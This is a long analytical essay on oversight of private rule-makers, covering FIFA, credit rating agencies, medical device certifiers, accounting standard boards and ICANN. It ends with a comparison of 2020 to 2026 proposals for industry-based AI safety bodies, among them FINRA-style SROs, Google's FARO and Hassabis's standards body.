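A complaint about FIFA's match calendar now tests the Superleague principle on a larger scale. FIFA decides when clubs must release players for international matches, and it sells the tournaments played on those dates. In October 2024 European Leagues, which represents professional leagues across the continent, complained to the European Commission with the players' union FIFPRO Europe and Spain's LaLiga. According to Federalna's *Evropske lige proširile žalbu EU protiv FIFA-e na ženski fudbal* (2026), they argued that FIFA had abused its dominant position by imposing the men's calendar, including the 2025 Club World Cup and the 2026 World Cup, and that the crowded schedule endangered players' health and domestic competitions.

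On 8 September 2026 European Leagues extended the complaint to the women's calendar, after 14 professional women's leagues joined it in June. European Leagues wants women's leagues to take part in decisions about the calendar. It also cited Infantino's abandoned plan to sell a stake in the World Cup business as evidence that commercial motives distort FIFA's decisions, according to Europa Press' *European Leagues amplia su denuncia a la FIFA* (2026).

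FIFA answered the original challenge by saying that its Council had unanimously approved the calendar after consulting leagues and unions, and it accused some leagues of commercial self-interest. The accusation is partly fair, because leagues also sell matches and would gain from more free dates. Somebody also has to set one calendar for everyone. But neither point explains why that body should be a seller with no duty to give the other sellers a vote.

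Both of the men's tournaments named in the complaint have now taken place, and the Commission is not publicly known to have opened formal proceedings. This fits its record. Zglinski found that it had started no formal competition case about football since 2006, although it can act without a complaint and the skating case showed that it can win. It had often turned complainants away for political reasons. Zglinski also cites research that describes football's influence over the EU institutions as a form of regulatory capture.

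On 9 November 2026 the European Commission renewed its cooperation agreement with UEFA until 2029. The text recognises UEFA as the sole European governing body but creates no legal rights or obligations, according to Gallagher (2026), in *European Commission backs UEFA and domestic football in renewed agreement*. A week later the Commission received a complaint about UEFA from the Union of European Clubs, so it will have to judge a body with which it has just agreed to cooperate. The Union objects that UEFA recognises a different association as the only representative of clubs and lets it nominate 16 of the 20 members of the committee that reviews tournament formats and prize money, according to Gallagher (2026), in *UEFA’s deal with European Football Clubs faces EU competition complaint*.

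The next day it published a 12-point plan for sport and guidance on how its competition rules apply after the recent judgments. The plan would create an independent monitor, EU Sportwatch, to publish reports, recommendations and a scoreboard of governance practices, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils 12-point plan to address sport governance, solidarity, and abuse* (2026). In Play the Game's *New EU sport strategy* (2026), founder Jens Sejer Andersen welcomed the idea but noted that nobody yet knows how the EU will set it up. A scoreboard can also mislead, as FIFA's full marks for ethics enforcement did in 2018. Sportwatch would be more useful if it recorded who can dismiss each overseer and what happened to the previous one.

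### What judges can and cannot do

Courts have been good at making procedures fairer, as with public hearings at CAS, and at opening markets, as with rival events and player transfers. They do not need political support to do this. Two speed skaters won a ruling that limits every federation selling events in the EU, whereas the Greek government had given in within days after FIFA suspended Greece.

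The most obvious weakness of the courts is that they are slow. Diarra's contract ended in 2014 and the judgment came in 2024, five years after he retired. Temporary orders under the Seraing ruling may shorten the wait for some athletes, but only for those who can pay lawyers at the start of a dispute.

Judges also depend on the cases that people bring. Zglinski points out that a reformer who wants better protection for players may find that the only pending lawsuits concern agents' fees. An athlete can complain about a ban, but a football association that benefits from patronage has no reason to sue over that patronage. A court can strike down a rule, but it cannot run the federation afterwards, audit its grants or read its Council's papers. None of the rulings described here removed an official.

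Competition law suits some of these tasks poorly because its main concepts are prices, output and consumers. Germany's competition authority had to examine whether the rule that keeps most football clubs under their members' control was lawful. The rule survived, but the case shows how a law designed to remove restrictions can threaten good ones as well. Hock and Gomtsian similarly warn that each state intervention in a private order raises the risk of larger ones that destroy the private order's advantages. So far the courts have left federations much freedom, and the more serious problem has been too little supervision between lawsuits.

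### New laws in Switzerland and England

Legislators can fill some of these gaps. Switzerland closed its bribery loophole in July 2016 by moving private bribery into the criminal code. Prosecutors no longer have to show that a bribe distorted competition between businesses, so the offence can cover payment for a vote on a World Cup host. Except in minor cases, they also no longer need a complaint from the injured party, which may be a federation that would rather keep the matter quiet. In a 2020 case under the old law, prosecutors dropped one bribery allegation against FIFA's former secretary general, Jérôme Valcke, after FIFA settled and withdrew its complaint.

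Another Swiss law, in force since 2016, requires banks to apply the same stricter checks to leaders of international sports federations as they do to politicians. These changes were useful, and Switzerland, as the state where FIFA is based, could make them without anyone's permission. However, they help only once somebody has noticed a payment, and they do not place FIFA under a public supervisor. No senior sports official is publicly known to have been convicted under the new offence for selling a vote.

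England has gone further by creating a permanent regulator, though for clubs and not for federations. The Football Governance Act became law in July 2025, after several historic clubs had become insolvent and six English clubs had joined the Super League. It set up the Independent Football Regulator, which will license the 116 clubs in the top five men's divisions. The regulator can:

- demand financial plans and attach conditions to a club's licence
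- test owners and directors, and force out unsuitable ones
- stop clubs from joining breakaway competitions or selling their stadiums without approval
- impose a settlement if the leagues cannot agree how to share television money
- fine a club up to 10 per cent of its revenue

England's Independent Football Regulator began by consulting on how it would license clubs and test their owners, so it has only a short record of using its stronger powers. Clubs fund it through a levy, but ministers appoint its board, which creates a risk of political favouritism. The commissioner for public appointments found that the culture secretary, Lisa Nandy, had broken the rules when she chose the first chairman, David Kogan, partly because she had not declared his donations to her campaign for the Labour leadership. She apologised and said the error was not deliberate.

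Football's governing bodies warned Britain about government interference, as they had warned other countries. Zglinski reports that similar warnings led Italy to narrow a planned law. The British government kept its regulator but dropped a clause that would have required it to consider foreign and trade policy when judging takeovers. England's market probably gave Britain some protection, since a European Championship without England would be hard to sell. A smaller country that copied the law might not have the same protection.

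### ClearingSport

After consulting more than 200 experts, Play the Game has proposed a body called ClearingSport to supervise sport worldwide, which neither Swiss prosecutors nor an English regulator can do. It would set minimum governance standards for all sports, monitor and enforce them, strengthen investigations, protect whistleblowers and offer fairer ways to settle disputes. Police and courts would keep their present roles. Governments and sports bodies would help found ClearingSport but not control it, and athletes, campaign groups and law-enforcement specialists would share in its decisions.

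Play the Game responds to the objection about cost by noting that elite sport has plenty of money, and it wants sponsors and broadcasters to contribute along with governments and federations. It cites an estimate that sports bodies took more than $1 billion in bribes during the 2010s, or about $100 million a year. If ClearingSport cost as much as WADA, whose 2027 budget is $56.3 million, it would have to prevent more than half of that bribery to pay for itself through reduced bribery alone. Preventing abuse and match-fixing would strengthen the case considerably. But specific funders would have to provide the money, and WADA has struggled to collect far smaller sums from governments that had agreed to pay.

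Jurisdiction is harder to establish, because a new international body cannot search an office or obtain bank records unless states give it that power. Play the Game wants a broad agreement among governments, sport and others, but a much narrower treaty against match-fixing had only 43 signatures and 14 ratifications when Zglinski wrote. Without a treaty, federations would have to submit voluntarily. WADA overcame this problem because federations that reject its code lose their place in the Olympics. The IOC would have less reason to impose that penalty for a body that could investigate the IOC.

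ClearingSport would need an overseer too. Dividing seats among many groups would make ClearingSport harder for any one group to capture, but could also leave nobody responsible when it failed, as happened with the IOC, which had many potential overseers. Play the Game's outline names the groups that should share in decisions, but not who could dismiss the people they appoint. The founders would need to settle that before the first serious dispute.

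## Private rule-makers in finance, product safety and the internet, 1998 to 2026

FIFA's failures might be due in large part to its control of the World Cup and to voters who depend on its grants. Credit rating agencies, product certifiers, accounting boards and ICANN, the coordinator of internet names, have nothing similar. A failure that occurs in both these organizations and sport probably has more general causes.

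| Private body | Where its power comes from | Who pays it | Public body above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit rating agencies | Financial rules that refer to ratings | Mostly the borrowers they rate | The SEC in the United States, a specialised authority in the EU |
| Certifiers of medical devices | EU law, which requires a certificate before sale | The manufacturers they inspect | The national authorities that license them |
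| International Accounting Standards Board | Laws that require companies to use its standards | Public levies, companies and audit firms | A board of securities regulators, since 2009 |
| ICANN | At first the US government, now its contracts with the industry | Companies that sell internet names | None since 2016, apart from California's attorney general |

### Ratings that the borrower pays for

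A credit rating is an opinion about how likely a borrower is to repay. Governments gave these opinions much of the force of law. In 1936 American regulators barred banks from buying bonds that the rating manuals classed as speculative, and in 1975 the SEC tied the capital that brokers had to hold to ratings from agencies it recognised. The Basel rules of 2004, an international standard for bank capital, went further. Under their simpler method, a bank that held $100 of a securitised bond needed $1.60 of its own capital if a private agency rated the bond AAA and $28, more than seventeen times as much, if the agency rated it BB.

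Agencies sold their ratings to investors until the early 1970s. Photocopiers then made it easy to share ratings without paying, and the agencies began to charge bond issuers instead. An agency would lose little business by offending one ordinary company out of thousands. It had more to lose with securitised debt, because a few investment banks kept coming back with new deals. The banks pooled mortgages and divided the claims on each pool into tranches, which bear losses in a fixed order, so the safest tranche could earn a AAA rating even if many of the loans were poor. A collateralised debt obligation (CDO) repeated the process with tranches of earlier deals.

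A bank could also show several agencies the loans in a planned deal, ask each for a preliminary view, and then choose among them. Jerome Fons, a managing director at Moody's until August 2007, put much of the blame for the crisis on this "rating shopping" and on payment by issuers, according to WatersTechnology's *'Issuer-Pays' Rating Model Draws Fire*.

Shopping for ratings inflates them even when every agency is honest. Suppose three agencies estimate that a pool of mortgages will lose 4, 6 and 8 per cent. The bank hires the agency that estimated 4 per cent, and investors never learn of the other two estimates. Across many deals, the published ratings will be too generous. An agency that keeps losing business this way has a reason to relax its methods.

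In *The Credit Rating Crisis*, Benmelech and Dlugosz (2009) looked for evidence of ratings shopping by comparing later downgrades of tranches rated by one agency with those of tranches rated by two or three. If banks had been shopping, a single rating would often mean that the other agencies had been less favourable. By January 2008, tranches with one rating were more likely to have been downgraded, and their downgrades were more severe, especially where the one agency was S&P.

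This is consistent with ratings shopping but does not prove it, since deals with a single rating may have been worse in ways the comparison missed. Other evidence is also consistent with shopping. Bonds that went into CDOs later suffered downgrades at least twice as severe as those of other bonds with the same initial rating. Agencies also rated deals more generously for issuers that brought them more business, especially when the deals were very complex.

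*The Credit Rating Crisis* (Benmelech and Dlugosz, 2009) lists write-downs of $520 billion at banks, insurers and asset managers, including $218 billion on CDOs built from asset-backed securities. According to Ichimura's seminar note on the paper, Citigroup had lost $34.1 billion on these CDOs by October 2008, AIG $33.2 billion and Merrill Lynch $26.1 billion. The official American inquiry into the financial crisis found that Moody's eventually downgraded 83 per cent of the mortgage securities it had rated AAA in 2006.

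Congress and the EU responded with closer supervision. A 2006 US law had required rating agencies to register with the SEC but barred the SEC from regulating the substance of their ratings. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 kept that ban, created an SEC office that examines every registered rating agency each year, and required federal agencies to remove ratings from their rules. In the EU, the European Securities and Markets Authority has supervised rating agencies directly since July 2011 and can fine them or withdraw their registration.

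Neither reform changed who pays the rating agencies. Congress asked the SEC to study a system in which a board would assign an agency to each securitised deal, but the SEC never introduced it. It relied instead on a rule requiring banks to share their data with agencies they have not hired, so that those agencies can publish unsolicited ratings, but they have rarely done so. The EU requires two ratings for a securitised deal, which makes it harder, but still possible, to shop for a favourable rating.

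The record since then is mixed. In 2015 S&P paid $77 million to the SEC and two states over its ratings of commercial mortgage deals, and accepted a one-year ban from part of that market. The SEC caught the misconduct, but most of it dated from 2011, when the Dodd-Frank Act was already in force and the crisis was recent. Dimitrov, Palia and Tang (2015) compared corporate bond ratings before and after the Act and found no evidence that they had become more accurate. The agencies gave lower ratings and raised more false alarms, apparently to protect themselves. These results concern ordinary companies, so they provide little evidence about securitised debt, where the worst failures occurred.

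Sport has no close equivalent of rating shopping, because an athlete cannot choose between two football federations. FIFA's monopoly gives it too much power over its members, but it also stops them from moving to a laxer regulator. Letting regulated firms choose among several private overseers removes the monopoly but lets the firms pick the most lenient overseer.

### The certifier of the PIP breast implants

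A company cannot sell breast implants in the EU without a certificate from a "notified body", usually a private firm that a national government has authorised to check medical devices. The manufacturer chooses and pays the firm. From 1997 the German company TÜV Rheinland certified Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a manufacturer in the south of France.

PIP filled most of its later implants with cheap industrial silicone not approved for medical use. French inspectors discovered this in March 2010, after surgeons reported unusual numbers of ruptures. By then, between 300,000 and 400,000 women worldwide had PIP implants. In 2013, a French court sentenced the founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to four years in prison for fraud.

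TÜV Rheinland visited the factory eight times between November 1998 and November 2008 and announced every visit in advance. Its job was to examine PIP's design file and its quality system, the procedures the company was supposed to follow to control production. In that time it never inspected PIP's business records or ordered a test of the implants. Mas told police that his staff hid the unapproved silicone before inspections. Purchase records could have exposed the fraud, because PIP was buying far too little approved gel for the number of implants it sold.

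The victims sued TÜV Rheinland because PIP was bankrupt. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, asked for €40,000, and her case reached the Court of Justice of the European Union. In February 2017 the court held that a certifier had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records, but had to take all necessary steps once it had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. It left the question of compensating patients to national law. Germany's highest civil court rejected Schmitt's claim that June because nothing had alerted TÜV Rheinland to a problem.

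French courts disagreed about whether TÜV Rheinland was liable. A court in Toulon ruled in 2013 that it was, an appeal court disagreed in 2015, and France's highest court set the appeal decision aside in 2018. In 2021 appeal courts in Aix-en-Provence and Paris found TÜV Rheinland negligent. The company has always argued that it was a victim of PIP's deception. That is true, but an inspection that works only when manufacturers are honest gives patients little protection.

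Courts made this certifier pay only after more than ten years, and in only some countries. Liability also encourages a certifier to do exactly what the rules require and document it well. If the rules do not require surprise visits, a careful lawyer may even advise against them, because what inspectors see could create a duty to act.

In 2012, reporters from the BMJ and The Daily Telegraph posed as the makers of a hip implant with a dangerous design, and a certifier in Slovakia was ready to approve it. This suggests that competition between certifiers had lowered standards. The PIP case does not show that, because PIP deceived its certifier.

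The EU rewrote the rules. Since May 2021, under its Medical Device Regulation, certifiers have had to:

- inspect each manufacturer's site without warning at least once every five years
- test samples of higher-risk devices, or check that they match the approved design
- change the lead auditor for a manufacturer after three years, as a general rule
- pass a fresh assessment by a team of national and EU experts before they can issue certificates

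Manufacturers must also tell a certifier if another certifier has refused an earlier application, which makes it easier to spot those shopping around for approval. But manufacturers still choose and pay their certifier.

The fresh assessments reduced the number of certifiers from about 80 to about 50, which suggests that they had some effect. They also caused a serious shortage of certifiers. So many devices were waiting for new certificates that in 2023 the EU extended its deadlines to 2027 and 2028, to keep older products from disappearing from hospitals. There is still no good evidence that implants have become safer. An overseer that raises its standards quickly needs enough qualified inspectors, or governments will come under pressure to lower them.

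### Public boards above the accounting and audit standard-setters

The International Accounting Standards Board (IASB), a private body in London, writes the rules that companies in more than 140 countries use to report their profits and debts. It cannot impose them. The EU, for example, has required its listed companies to use these rules since 2005, but it examines each new standard and can reject all or part of it. The trustees of a private foundation appoint the board's members and raise its money.

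The main threat to the IASB came from governments. In October 2008 many European banks held assets whose market prices were collapsing, and accounting rules required them to report the losses. EU leaders wanted banks to be able to move some of these assets into a category not valued at market prices. The European Commission was prepared to rewrite the standard for Europe if the board refused. On 13 October the board gave way, changing the standard without public consultation and letting banks backdate the change to 1 July.

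Regulators had already been discussing a public body to supervise the foundation, and in early 2009 they created the Monitoring Board, whose founding members included the SEC, the European Commission and Japan's financial regulator. It approves the appointment of trustees and can ask them to consider a problem, but it cannot veto or rewrite a standard. The foundation also tightened its procedures. In an emergency, the IASB may now shorten a public consultation if three-quarters of the trustees agree, but it may not skip it.

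This is a sensible division of labour, and it has worked reasonably well so far. It gives public authorities a say in who runs the system but makes it harder for them to dictate an accounting rule at short notice. The consultation rule would probably have helped more in 2008 than the Monitoring Board, some of whose members represent governments that might apply such pressure. Governments that help to fund and oversee WADA have the same conflict of interest.

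The accounting profession set the international standards for auditors through boards inside its own worldwide body, the International Federation of Accountants (IFAC), which funded and staffed them. After the American energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 amid accounting fraud, regulators formed a Monitoring Group. In 2005 they set up the Public Interest Oversight Board, which checked nominations to the standard-setting boards and monitored how those boards worked.

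Fifteen years later, in 2020, the same regulators concluded that this had not been enough. Their Monitoring Group recommended moving the boards out of IFAC and limiting practising auditors to a minority of the seats. The boards moved to a new foundation in 2023, although much of their money still comes from the profession. The Oversight Board could confirm that the boards had consulted properly and could reject an unsuitable nominee, but it could do little about the regulated profession employing the staff who wrote the first drafts.

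### ICANN and the end of the American contract

Some writers on AI governance treat ICANN as a success worth copying, according to *International AI Institutions*, a review of proposals for new AI bodies. ICANN's history is a good test of what happens when a government stops supervising a private rule-maker and the rule-maker's users take over the supervision.

ICANN's authority over the system that turns internet names into numeric addresses came from the US government. President Clinton ordered the Commerce Department in 1997 to privatise the system, and the following year the department signed an agreement with ICANN, a new Californian non-profit corporation. From 2000 ICANN also carried out the central technical tasks, known as the IANA functions, under a contract that cost the government nothing. The Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation's *Preserving the Multistakeholder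 Model of Internet Governance* (2015) records that the department renewed the contract several times and opened it to competition in 2012. Lawrence Strickling, the official in charge, told the senators that his agency had no control over ICANN's policies. But the agency could in principle have given the contract to another organisation, and no government could threaten FIFA in that way.

In March 2014 the department announced that it would give up this role if internet companies, users and technical experts could agree on a replacement, but it ruled out any plan that put governments in charge. Three months before the Zurich arrests, Senator John Thune, the committee's chairman, said he feared that without the contract ICANN might become like FIFA, rich and unresponsive to those it was supposed to serve. After the arrests, CircleID's *FIFA and the Perils of No Accountability* (2015) called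 ICANN "light years away from FIFA", but argued that it too needed someone able to tell it to stop.

ICANN's *Background Information*, a reading list on accountability, has included Pielke's paper on FIFA since December 2014, along with a charter for international campaign groups. This suggests that some of the reformers were interested in the comparison with FIFA, but the list does not record who chose the paper or what anyone learned from it.

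American oversight ended on 30 September 2016. In its place, ICANN's bylaws created the Empowered Community, a legal entity under Californian law. Its five members represent the regional registries of internet addresses, the managers of country domains such as .uk, the generic domains such as .com, individual users, and governments. Acting together, they can:

- reject ICANN's budgets, its strategic plans and ordinary changes to its bylaws
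- approve or block changes to its fundamental bylaws and the sale of most of its assets
- remove individual directors or recall the whole board
- make the board reconsider a decision, or start an independent review

According to ICANN's summary of the proposals, the working group that designed these powers wanted the review's rulings to bind ICANN and be enforceable in any court that recognises international arbitration. On paper, this is a far stronger check than FIFA's members or the IOC's critics have. The Empowered Community's members also do not depend on ICANN's board for grants the way many football associations depend on FIFA.

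### The sale of the .org registry

The first serious test came in November 2019, when the Internet Society, a non-profit, agreed to sell the Public Interest Registry (PIR) to the investment firm Ethos Capital for $1.13 billion (Murphy, 2020, *"Dangerous precedent" as ICANN rejects $1.13 billion .org buyout*). PIR runs the .org domain, which many charities use. Under the deal, it would become a for-profit company and take on a $360 million loan, almost four times its 2018 revenue of nearly $95 million. Five months before the announcement, ICANN had removed the limits on .org prices, which made the registry more attractive to a buyer.

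The Empowered Community had no power to approve or reject the sale. The address registries' group asked to inspect ICANN's records to find out whether it might need to use its other powers. ICANN would not release more information, according to Domain Incite's *ICANN refuses to release more info on .org deal*.

PIR's contract required the consent of ICANN's board to a change of control and forbade the board to withhold it unreasonably. The board refused on 30 April 2020. Its reasons, given in ICANN's *Approved Board Resolutions* (2020), were that the debt would benefit the Internet Society and the investors but not PIR or its customers, and that PIR would lose the legal duties that came with non-profit status. PIR had also offered new promises to .org users, but ICANN would have had to enforce most of them itself. The board added that it had received more than 30 letters and had met protesters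 outside its offices.

A letter from California's attorney general, who supervises non-profit corporations in the state, probably had more influence. On 15 April he urged ICANN to reject the sale and said he would take "whatever action necessary" to protect the non-profit community. The board rejected the sale 15 days later, though it had been asking PIR hard questions since December and might have refused anyway. Ethos complained that the refusal set a dangerous precedent for the industry.

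The sale of .org failed because of a contract clause, loud public opposition and the authority of California's elected attorney general over ICANN. The powers created in 2016 played almost no part. California could intervene because ICANN is a type of corporation that the state supervises. Switzerland has never intervened in this way in football. This protection depends on where ICANN is based and who holds the attorney general's office there.

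### A binding review that changed little

In February 2020, Namecheap, a company that sells domain names, challenged the removal of the price limits through independent review. Three years later, a panel ruled that ICANN had broken its bylaws and acted too secretively when it renewed the .org and .info contracts, according to *Namecheap abandons fight for .org price caps* (Murphy, 2026).

The panel recommended that ICANN commission an economic study, decide whether to restore the limits and, if so, approach the registries. It did not order ICANN to restore them. ICANN obtained the study, and in November 2024 its board resolved to keep the contracts as they were (ICANN 2024). The trade news site Domain Incite reported that a Los Angeles court confirmed in February 2025 that the panel's findings were valid. But in July 2025 Namecheap failed to get the court to impose a remedy, and in November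 it dropped a second review.

ICANN broke its rules, lost before an independent panel, and got the contracts it wanted anyway. Its decision to drop price limits may still have been right, since most other registries had none. PIR has not raised .org prices, but the for-profit company that runs .info has raised its price by 75 per cent, from $10.84 in 2019 to $19. If a review panel can only find a breach and recommend further thought, the board that broke the rules keeps the final decision.

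### Two petitions without a second supporter

ICANN's bylaws also require the community to review its accountability and transparency every five years. The third review ended in 2020. The board delayed the fourth for a year in 2024 and indefinitely in May 2025. The users' committee (ALAC) tried to make the board reconsider, which was the first attempt to use the Empowered Community's powers against the board. The attempt needed support from three of the Empowered Community's five groups and objections from no more than one. No other group supported it and the country-domain managers objected, according to *ICANN to review reviews after review review request fails* (Murphy, 2025).

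In May 2026 the board approved a change to the bylaws that allowed a longer pause, and ALAC tried to have it rejected. In its *Rejection Action Petition Notice* (2026), ALAC calculated that the next review might not report until September 2029, nine years after the last one. It complained that ICANN had fallen behind on its own rules and was now changing them while concentrating on a profitable new round of domain names. The petition needed one more group to go forward. Empowered Community Administration's *Rejection Process Termination Notice* (2026) records that it ended on 9 June because none had joined.

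The other groups had reasons for not supporting ALAC's petitions, so the petitions may have failed on their merits. The country-domain managers had argued in 2025 that ICANN's reviews had multiplied until volunteers could not keep up, and that the community should first decide which ones it needed. That answers ALAC's later complaint that the others had dismissed its first petition without explanation. Minutes of the GNSO Council (2026), which represents the generic domains, show that internet providers shared some of ALAC's concerns but did not want to undermine a team halfway through redesigning the reviews. The address registries asked their members for views and received none in favour, according to NRO's *Follow-up Notice to the RIR Community* (2026).

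The procedure still made failure likely. The GNSO Council had seven days to respond, too few for the companies that sell domain names to agree on an official position, and any group that does not respond in effect sides with the board. The council's support also required a majority in each of its two houses. One house consists mainly of companies under contract to ICANN, so the industry that ICANN regulates could have blocked the council's support even if every other member had favored it.

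By contrast, the board cannot change a fundamental bylaw if the community stays silent. At least three community groups must vote in favour, as Alejandra Reynoso of the country-domain managers explained at a forum that ICANN (2026) held two days after the petition failed. The forum dealt with two uncontroversial changes, one of which lets members of a technical committee send substitutes. Those changes needed the approval of three groups, but the board could postpone the main review of its own accountability without a community vote, because an ordinary bylaw sets the review schedule.

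## Proposals for private and hybrid AI safety bodies, 2020 to 2026

ICANN lost its government supervisor in 2016. Most proposals for AI safety bodies include one from the start. A private organisation would write the rules and run the tests, and a public agency could overrule it. But the body closest to opening, which Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning together, would reportedly have no government supervisor.

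### Licensed regulators and treaty bodies

In 2020 the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, proposed a system of "regulatory markets". A government would decide how safe it wanted AI to be and license private regulators to achieve that. Every AI company would have to hire one of these regulators, pay its fees and follow its rules. A company that disliked its regulator could switch to another. Each regulator would have its own owners and board, and the government would supervise them all by threatening to withdraw their licences.

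Competition among private regulators might produce better tests, but it also encourages companies to choose a lenient regulator, as banks did with credit rating agencies. The government would have to spot the lax regulators, which is hard when the harm is rare. Suppose a strict regulator's clients have a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and a lax regulator's clients have a 1 in 1,000 chance. After ten years, the lax regulator would still have a 99 per cent chance of a clean record. Thomas (2026) argued in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* that the government would end up running its own tests to check the private ones, so two sets of experts would do the same work.

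In 2023, after ChatGPT made AI a political subject, several groups proposed international bodies. OpenAI's leaders suggested an AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Lewis Ho and colleagues, some of them at Google DeepMind, sketched four institutions, including one that would set international standards and monitor whether countries followed them. Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an organisation that would certify countries rather than companies. Its members would refuse to import AI products from uncertified countries. Each member would enforce the rules at home, where companies could presumably appeal to the courts.

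States would belong to such bodies and would normally pay for them, as they do for other treaty organisations. No body with these powers is known to exist. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that 21 countries and the EU called for international oversight of frontier AI on 22 September 2026.

### Certification in return for protection from lawsuits

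In 2025, Dean Ball, an American policy analyst, proposed that the government certify private governing bodies that AI developers could choose to join. A developer that joined and followed the body's rules would be protected from lawsuits over harm its customers caused with its models. A body could not compel developers that stayed out to do anything. If a body lost its certification because of one member's safety failure, all its members would lose the protection, so they would have a reason to monitor each other.

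Thomas doubts that this pressure would work in a body with only a few members. He also discusses SB 813, a California bill still pending in April 2026. It would set up a state commission to license "independent verification organizations" and give liability benefits to the companies they verified. AI companies would have no direct role in setting the standards. He considers this a weakness because they have the expertise, though it also makes capture harder.

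Both schemes give up some legal accountability in return for more supervision. For the worst risks, little is lost, because a company knows it would go bankrupt long before it had paid for the damage from a catastrophe. The exchange is harder to defend for ordinary harms such as fraud, because victims would lose the right to bring lawsuits that can succeed.

### FINRA's origin and record

FINRA, the model for most of the American proposals of 2026, grew out of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, which let stock exchanges largely govern themselves. William O. Douglas, an early SEC chairman, said the government should keep a shotgun behind the door and hope never to use it, according to *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI* (Frazier, 2026), published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. In 1938 Congress extended the arrangement to dealers who traded outside the exchanges.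 The dealers' association merged with the New York Stock Exchange's regulatory arm in 2007 to form FINRA.

Self-regulation left gaps, and in 1975 Congress gave the SEC much more control over the private bodies. More of their rules and disciplinary decisions now needed the SEC's approval or were open to its review. The SEC also gained more power to change their rules, write its own and enforce the law directly.

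FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms. Its budget of $1.3 billion comes from industry fees and is almost as large as the SEC's. Its board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry. FINRA can fine, suspend or bar for life brokers, who can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court.

FINRA's record is mixed. In 1994 a scandal broke over Nasdaq dealers who kept the gap between their buying and selling prices wide by avoiding quotes in odd eighths of a dollar. The SEC responded by requiring FINRA's predecessor, which was responsible for policing the dealers, to put more public members on its board. FINRA created an office for whistleblowers after Bernie Madoff's fraud had gone undetected for years.

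More recent complaints are that FINRA is too lenient. Kahn (2026) reported in *A FINRA for AI?* that Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement at FINRA, has said some large brokerages find an occasional multimillion-dollar fine cheaper than obeying the rules. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk firms "restricted" but did not use it in the first year. The consultancy SLCG found at least 13 firms that seemed to qualify. SLCG advises on securities lawsuits, so it has an interest in finding bad brokers, but it used public records that others can check.

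Thomas points out in FINRA's favour that the SEC has repeatedly compared self-regulation with the alternatives and judged its benefits greater. The SEC has an interest in this conclusion, since it might have to do FINRA's work itself if FINRA disappeared.

### The American designs of 2026

Mark Thomas, then a Harvard law student, proposed a supervised SRO for frontier AI in April. Congress would make membership compulsory, and a new agency would have the final say over rules and enforcement. The Frontier Model Forum, the companies' existing safety association, would become the SRO, and its board would include a seat for each member and independent directors. In one of his examples, if a model scores above a set threshold on a test of biological risk, its developer must run further tests and may not release it if the results are poor. If the developer releases it anyway, the SRO can suspend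 the model and fine the developer. If the SRO does nothing, the agency can sue.

In June, Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposed a similar body, a frontier AI regulatory organisation (FARO). Google lists the American Medical Association as one model for a regulator that binds its members, although state medical boards, not the association, license American doctors. At first, a professional auditor would check once a year whether each company had followed its own published safety framework. The company would hire the auditor, could fix problems before the report became final, and would send the result confidentially to the FARO. Walker (2026), in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*, calls these audits voluntary.

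In the early years, a company would therefore write the standard for its own audit and pay the auditor, and the public would not see the report. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), companies' frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds and clear decision authority, so an auditor might find that a company had fully complied with a vague commitment. Google's case for confidentiality is reasonable because publishing a weakness could help attackers. But a public summary could omit the technical details and still show whether a company had passed.

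Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published his own version, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, on 14 July. It proposes a Frontier AI Standards Body that would set benchmarks to decide which models count as frontier models, and would test those models for dangerous cyber and biological capabilities and for deception. Companies would submit models voluntarily up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them before release in the United States. Hassabis does not say who would decide that the tests were reliable enough. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, therefore asked for a precise timetable for making the tests mandatory, Kahn reported.

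Days later, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a plan for a similar body under the SEC, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed Hassabis's idea, and David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser and a frequent opponent of regulation, saw merit in it. Others were hostile, including Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, who reportedly advised Trump against it (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*).

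Thomas (2026) revised his proposal at the end of July in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*. Member companies would now elect the industry governors, and independent governors would outnumber them by two or three. A levy on firms that sell computing power would replace fees from AI companies, so no single developer could threaten the budget. The supervisor would develop from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests AI models. It would set the threshold for membership, because existing members would gain from setting it to suit themselves. He suggested starting with models trained using at least 10^26 calculations.

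Most of these changes reduce the influence of individual companies, but one of Thomas's rules strengthens the industry as a group. An independent candidate would need majority support from the industry governors as well as from the sitting independents. On a board with ten industry governors, like FINRA's, any five could block an independent they disliked. Thomas wants governors whom the industry respects, but the rule could also exclude someone who had criticised the companies, perhaps with good reason.

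| Design | Who pays | Board | Supervisor | What it could compel | Appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas's SRO, July version | Sellers of computing power, through a levy | Independent majority, with elected industry governors | An agency built from CAISI | Tests before use, audits and lighter penalties; the supervisor handles major violations | The SRO's board, the supervisor, then a federal court |
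| Google's FARO | Industry | Independent and industry directors, in unstated proportions | A federal agency, such as Commerce, Treasury or Energy | Safety standards and a declaration before release; later, perhaps, audits against common standards | None described |
| Hassabis's Standards Body | Mostly industry | Includes independent experts and open-source representatives | The federal government, with no agency named | Nothing at first; later, a pass before release in the US | None described |
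| White House plan | Not reported | Not reported | The SEC | Not reported | Not reported |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Not reported | Undecided | None | Not settled | Not reported |

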